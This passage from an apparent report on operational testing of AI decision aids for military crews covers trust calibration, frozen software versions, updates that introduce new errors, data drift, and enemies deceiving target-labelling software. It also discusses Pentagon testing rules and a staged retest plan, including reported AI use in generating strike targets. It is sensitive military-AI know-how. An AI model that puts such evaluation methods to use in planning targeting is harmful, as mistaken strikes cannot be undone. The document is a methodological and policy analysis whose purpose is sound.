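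Trust can rise without performance improving. Participants' trust in Alice grew with each session, and by the third they rated her about as helpful as other teams rated their human third player. But the gap in scores, not significant in the first session, was significant in the second and third. A tester with only the questionnaires would have concluded that the teams were overcoming their problems. The reliance table checks calibration more directly, because it shows whether crews follow the software more often when it is right.

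The department's guidance does not provide a ready-made team score either. Its guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical. Its autonomy guidebook suggests measuring whether team members perceive and understand the situation, whether their roles are clear and how well they communicate, along with accuracy, response time and how far they carry out the commander's intent. But in the same guidebook the department admits that its teaming measures are immature and that current metrics do not determine how to measure a team's effectiveness. The autonomy guidebook also excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act" and the automation of tasks in human-operated systems, which would rule out the software on a gunner's display.

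Test pilots have used rating scales for decades, such as the Cooper-Harper scale for aircraft handling. In *Artificial Intelligence—Trust But Verify* (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025), the former military test pilot Robert Joslin notes that these scales rate the pilot and aircraft together, so a skilled or alert pilot can improve the aircraft's rating. The steps on these scales are also unequal, so a 6 is not twice as bad as a 3. A tester should report how many crews gave each rating, since an average could mislead.

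Joslin proposes a new scale for aircraft with AI that rates each pilot intervention from 1 to 6, depending on how serious the situation was and whether the pilot could use an existing procedure or had to improvise. Evaluators must also check whether each intervention was appropriate, which is the same distinction as between good and bad overrides in the reliance table. The scale would help developers find the most dangerous failures. But if the pilot doesn't intervene, the flight counts as normal, with no safety consequences. The scale therefore has no rating for a pilot who should have taken over and didn't. That error is equivalent to following a wrong label, as the crews did 24 times.

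## Keeping the comparison valid when the algorithm changes

Every design described so far assumes that the aided arm uses the same software in every run, and that crews will use that same software in service. If the software changes halfway through a trial, the aided arm's average mixes results from two products. If it changes a month after the trial, the measured uplift applies to a product the army no longer uses. In their advice on trials of decision aids, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explicitly assume that nobody retrains or updates the algorithm between the first decision and the last.

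The usual safeguard is a *frozen version*, a copy of the software whose parameters and settings the tester records and nobody changes until the test ends. It helps with only some of the ways the assumption can fail.

| What changes | Does this affect ordinary software too? | Does a frozen version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adjusts the software during the test | Yes, through patches | Yes |
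| The same input produces different outputs | Sometimes, through timing faults | Not always |
| The developer updates the software after the test | Yes | Only until the update |
| Inputs stop resembling those the developer planned for | Yes, but the failures are often easier to see | No |
| Crews learn when to trust the software | Yes | No |
| Enemies learn to deceive it | Yes, as decoys deceive radar | No, and it may help them |

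Updates are harder to handle when the software is a *learned component*, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than rules written by a programmer. A programmer who patches ordinary software can usually list the functions that changed, and testers can concentrate on those. But retraining may alter millions of parameters at once, so it can change the output for any case, including those the developer did not mean to change.

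### Retraining and tuning during the test

Suppose crews without the software succeed in 70% of engagements on each day of a four-day trial. The company's engineers adjust the software every night, and aided crews score 72%, 76%, 80% and 84%. The average uplift is 8 points, but no single version produced it. The last version appears to add 14 points, although some of that gain could come from the crews' practice. The engineers may also have fitted the software to this particular range, so that it will do worse elsewhere. The software in the July 2026 DASH event may have changed between runs in the same way.

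A frozen version has to include the model's parameters, the detection threshold, the video compression, the written instructions given to a language model and the documents it can search, because all of these affect the output. The tester can compute a digital fingerprint of the files before the first run and check that it still matches after the last. If the model runs on a company's own servers, the contract should require the company to keep the same version available throughout the test.

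If a fault is so serious that the trial can't continue without a fix, the tester should count the runs after it as a test of a new version and compare them only with unaided runs from the same period.

### Random variation in the outputs

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. This randomness makes each run less informative, but it does not bias the estimate of uplift as long as the software varies as much in service as it did in the trial.

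Random variation causes more trouble when a tester compares two versions on stored cases. If rerunning the old version turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, an update that produces similar numbers of changes may have had no effect. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, avoided this problem by setting each model always to choose the most probable next word. This method is suitable only if crews will use that setting in service. Otherwise, running every case several times and comparing how often each version is right is better.

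Training is partly random. The Department of Defense warns in Manual 5000.101 that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. A developer who retrains a model with the same data and method therefore can't assume that the earlier test result still applies.

### Updates after the test

Suppose the tester runs the old and new versions of the gunner's labelling software on 400 stored cases with known answers.

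| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 308 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 50 |

The new version corrects 30 errors and introduces 12, a net gain of 18 cases. Its accuracy is 84.5%, up from 80%. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired results like these, uses only the 42 cases on which the versions differ:

(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) ≈ 7.7

If the versions were equally good, a value this high would occur less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1.4 to 7.6 points, so the new version is almost certainly better on its own.

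Crews may do worse with an updated algorithm that makes fewer errors overall if they keep the habits they learned with the old version. Suppose the old version's labels were always right for vehicles in the open but right only half the time for vehicles under camouflage nets. Crews learned to follow the labels on vehicles in the open and to use their own judgement on netted vehicles, where it was right 70% of the time. The update corrects 30 errors on netted vehicles but introduces 12 on vehicles in the open.

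| Right answers | Netted vehicles (160) | Vehicles in the open (240) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 80 | 240 | 320 (80%) |
| New version alone | 110 | 228 | 338 (84.5%) |
| Crews with old version | 112 | 240 | 352 (88%) |
| Crews with new version, same habits | 112 | 228 | 340 (85%) |

The software improved by 4.5 points, but the team got 3 points worse. The software's 30 corrections did not help the team because crews no longer looked at those labels, and its 12 new errors came where crews had stopped checking.

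Experience with the new version might not fully fix this. If the new errors all occurred in heavy rain, where 12 of 24 labels were now wrong, crews could learn to ignore labels in the rain as well. They would then get about 86% right, still less than with the old version. To do better, they would have to start using the labels on netted vehicles as a second opinion, and their experience would give them no reason to. The example is extreme because real errors rarely fall into such a neat category. If crews had never worked out where the old version failed, the update would probably have helped them.

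### Experiments with updated software

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, found the same effect in an online game. Players classified 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed, which earned and cost them nothing. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares, which players could learn from their results.

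After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. For example, the updated Marvin might be wrong only about small blue squares. These players earned more than players whose Marvin stayed the same. Other players got an equally accurate Marvin that made errors where the old one had made none, and they earned less than players who got no update.

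The payments help to explain this. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 after it. Accepting one new error in every 80 objects would cancel that gain. With milder penalties, the update might have done no harm. Players also had only 75 objects in which to learn the new pattern, whereas a crew might use the same version for months.

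Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In the 400-case example it is 308/320, or 96%. Their retrained models were much less compatible, at 40% to 76%, on tasks such as predicting which hospital patients would die. But they trained the first version of each model on 200 examples and the second on 5,000, a far bigger change than most updates to mature software.

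Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty to the usual measure of error:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version keep more of the old version's right answers. In the paper's experiments, a moderate λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot.

Later researchers have found the same kind of new errors, which they call *negative flips*, in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some updates and tasks, with more flips where the new model was only slightly better overall. It also describes a training method that reduces them. Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips from signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked best for every task and update. Their models were small by current standards. Still,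 a tester who wants to know which answers an update has broken should run the cases on the new model rather than rely on such signals.

Another remedy is to keep the old version running alongside the new one and choose between their answers case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises this method among several others. This approach could preserve what crews have learned about the old version, but only if the rule for choosing is good.

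Crews may not notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to match photographs from the American Civil War with the help of face recognition software that switched at random between a 2017 model and a much better one from 2021. Participants noticed 57% of the switches, but also reported a switch 62% of the time when there had been none.

With the newer model, people found 63% of the true matches that appeared in the search results, up from 56% with the older one. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement. But their measure leaves out much of the benefit, because the newer model's results contained 76% of all the true matches and the older model's only 54%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that people found roughly 48% of all true matches with the newer model and 30% with the older one, even though they didn't know about the update.

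None of the participants in these experiments were military crews. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers into five quite different kinds of team and doubt that findings transfer between them. The experiments show that updating to a more accurate algorithm can make a team perform worse, but not how often this would happen in a tank.

### Inputs unlike the training data

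A frozen version can become less useful when the conditions around it change. An army might train its software on summer footage and then fight in snow, fit a new camera, or meet a vehicle that was not in the training data. Ordinary software often stops or reports an error when it receives an input its programmers did not expect, but a learned detector may label the unfamiliar vehicle as confidently as any other, so the crew gets no warning.

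The measured uplift applies only to conditions like those in the trial, so the tester should include some conditions the developers did not prepare for. After fielding, someone has to watch for *data drift*, a change in the inputs over time. Warning signs include a fall in the software's average confidence or a sudden change in how many vehicles it reports. These signs indicate a change, but not whether the labels are wrong, because nobody in combat has a list of the right answers. Analysts therefore need to check a sample of recordings by hand and add the useful ones to the stored cases.

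### Crews who learn over months

A two-week trial measures what the software does for people who have used it for two weeks. Of 274 randomised trials of decision aids that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with the way users change as they gain experience. They separate several effects, which these invented results after six months illustrate:

| Crews | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Have never had the software | 70% |
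| Are using it for the first time | 76% |
| Have used it for six months | 82% |
| Have just lost it after six months | 66% |

The immediate effect is 6 points (76 minus 70). Experience with the software adds another 6 points, which Wang and Baiocchi call the *habituation effect*, so the full uplift is 12 points. The *skilling effect* is −4 points (66 minus 70), because crews who relied on the software got worse at working without it.

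Habituation can also worsen the team's performance if crews stop checking the labels or grow tired of false alarms. A short trial would then overstate the lasting benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some crews the software throughout, some never, and having others start or stop using it at staggered times. With five time points, this design requires at least ten crews, one for each pattern, and more to separate a pattern's effect from one crew's ability. It also leaves fewer crews for the main comparison. A tester with few crews would do better to compare aided and unaided groups throughout and perhaps take the software away from a few crews at the end.

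Frequent updates make it harder for a crew to learn where the algorithm fails. If that takes three months and a new version arrives every two, the crew may never catch up.

### Enemies who learn to deceive the software

An opposing force that first meets the software in a trial has had no chance to study it, but a real enemy may capture a copy and try out paint, nets and decoys until the software gives wrong labels. Freezing the version makes this easier, because a trick that works once will probably keep working. The uplift measured in the trial may therefore be higher than crews will get after the enemy has adapted.

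The tester can give the opposing force a copy of the software and some weeks to practise against it. The same force should be free to deceive the unaided crews however works best, or the comparison will be biased against the software. People may see through a pattern that fools the software, in which case the team's performance will drop less than the algorithm's does when tested alone.

Updates can also make a model vulnerable to hostile inputs that the old one handled correctly, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes. The stored cases should therefore include known deceptions.

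### What the Pentagon's manual requires

Manual 5000.101 covers most of these problems. Some of the test cases that testers withhold from developers must differ from the training data. Test plans must specify when, how and how often developers train the models, including during test events. They must also use records of data and model versions to show how the AI's inputs and outputs have changed.

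The requirements continue after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the design or environment that might require more testing. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift promptly and to return to an earlier version when a new one causes problems. Live-fire testing must include attempts to deceive the AI and to poison its data.

The manual relies heavily on disclosure. It requires a plan to state whether training will occur during a test, but doesn't forbid the training or explain how to analyse the results. It also has the programme manager write the criteria that will trigger new operational tests, but doesn't suggest any. A manager who has to pay for those tests has a reason to write criteria that will rarely be met.

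Its largest gap is its scope. As well as generative AI, the manual leaves out reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error from rewards) and "other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense promised to update it when test procedures for them matured. (Even so, it requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, a fault mostly associated with generative AI.)

The exclusion still stood in mid-2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, shows no change to the December 2024 text as of 10 July 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, lists no later guidance on operational tests of AI up to April 2026. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) and its guidebook on autonomous systems both came out after the manual, but they are for developmental testers.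 Newer guidance could exist as a memorandum, which might not appear on either list.

### Language models and the 30-day target

The armed forces began using AI in combat before these procedures were in place. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used the language model Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In May, after a dispute with Claude's developer, the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Staff who had learned one model's weaknesses may now have to learn those of a different model.

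Language models are also common in office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for them, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It added two more models in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for supplier arrangements that let it deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* instead describes a mandate to deploy them within that time. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month deadline.

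Practice has been slower, at least for new suppliers. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined the portal only after months of security testing. Security testing does not measure whether staff work better with the product.

The 30-day target applies to language models, which the manual leaves out. A program that labels vehicles has detailed test procedures but is not subject to the target. The general rules on operational testing still cover systems that contain language models, but they help little with the problems described here.

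### Test reports that came too late

The Navy's sonar programme struggled to test a new version every two years. It finished operational testing of the 2009 version in early fiscal 2012, too late for the results to influence the 2011 version, according to DOT&E's *A-RCI* report for fiscal 2015. Most operational testing was also incomplete when each version first went to sea, so the fleet took on extra risk.

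The 2011 version did no better. Testing ran from May 2013 to August 2014. DOT&E sent an interim memorandum in September 2014, but the full report came in November 2015, by which time the Navy had been planning tests of the next version for a year.

The full report came 30 months after the first test. If a supplier released a new language model every three months, ten versions would appear in that time. A report on the first version could still help if it explained how crews use such software, but its uplift figure would be of little use.

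### A retest ladder

Testers cannot run a full crewed trial for every update. A practical alternative is to test in steps, starting with the cheapest, with written criteria for moving from each step to the next. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Test | When to run it | What should trigger the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cases, with no operators | Every new version, and every change to settings or data feeds | Any new error of a kind named in advance as dangerous, or new errors in more than 2% of the cases the old version got right |
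| Replay with operators | After a trigger from the stored cases, or a change to the display | A worse team result in any important condition, or a marked change in how often operators follow the software |
| Small crewed trial, including an unaided arm | After a trigger from the replay, or when the sensor, theatre, tactics or crew's role changes | No further test: the army fields the version, has it fixed or keeps the old one |

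In the 400-case example, the new version fails on 12 of the 320 cases (3.75%) that the old one got right, so the tester runs a replay. The operators should be people who know the old version well. Newcomers have no habits from the old version to mislead them, so they could easily do better with the new one and hide the problem.

The replay should include all 42 cases on which the versions differ, mixed with perhaps 160 of the others. Both versions label the other cases the same way, so operators' performance on them mainly shows whether their general trust has changed. This mix exaggerates how much the update changed, so the tester has to weight the results to match the original 400 cases.

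A small crewed trial can catch only serious problems. With eight crews and the variation assumed for the earlier crossover, it would reliably detect a change of about 16 points. It should be run periodically even without a trigger, because the cheaper tests may miss changes in tactics or in the enemy. DOT&E similarly recommended testing the sonar against an advanced diesel submarine for at least every second version, and whenever new sensors or software improved the ability to hunt submarines.

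Testers should also compare each version with the last one that crews tried in the field, because a few new errors in each of ten updates could otherwise add up unnoticed. They should tell developers only how many errors fell into each category, because developers who see the individual cases can fix those and leave similar ones unfixed.

### Whether speed justifies lighter testing

Testers can easily overlook the harm that delay causes. If an update would raise crews' success rate by 3 percentage points and they fight 1,000 engagements a month, six months of testing means 180 fewer successes. An enemy may also be updating its own software meanwhile. The sonar reports strengthen the case for speed, because a slow test can delay or burden a programme without improving the next version. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the Pentagon's approach, consider its removal of old barriers to AI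 necessary and overdue.

But the calculation assumes that the update helps. In the example of the netted vehicles, a more accurate version lowered the team's score by 3 points, so fielding it untested for six months would lose the same 180 successes. Nobody could tell from the software's accuracy alone which of the two updates helped the team.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste can also defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and work around it. They offer no trial as evidence, and operators might just as easily trust the model too much. Their argument about capacity is better supported. The June memorandum made reliability one of its four pillars but assigned no office to check it and no money for the work. The January strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, which presumably include much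 of Manual 5000.101.

A 30-day deadline allows some useful testing. A computer can run 400 stored cases in hours, and a replay could fit into the remaining weeks if the laboratory, recordings and operators were ready beforehand. The Navy's 2016 sonar replay took from August to December, so finishing a replay in time would require a permanent team rather than one assembled for each version.

The case for fielding first is strongest when mistakes do little harm and the old version is easy to restore, as with a program that drafts routine reports. It is much weaker for software that proposes targets, because restoring the old version cannot undo mistaken killings.

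An army that can't equip every unit at once could also choose at random which units get the new version first and compare them with the others for a few weeks. This adds little delay, but it works only if someone can establish afterwards which decisions were right, and that is much easier in training than in war.
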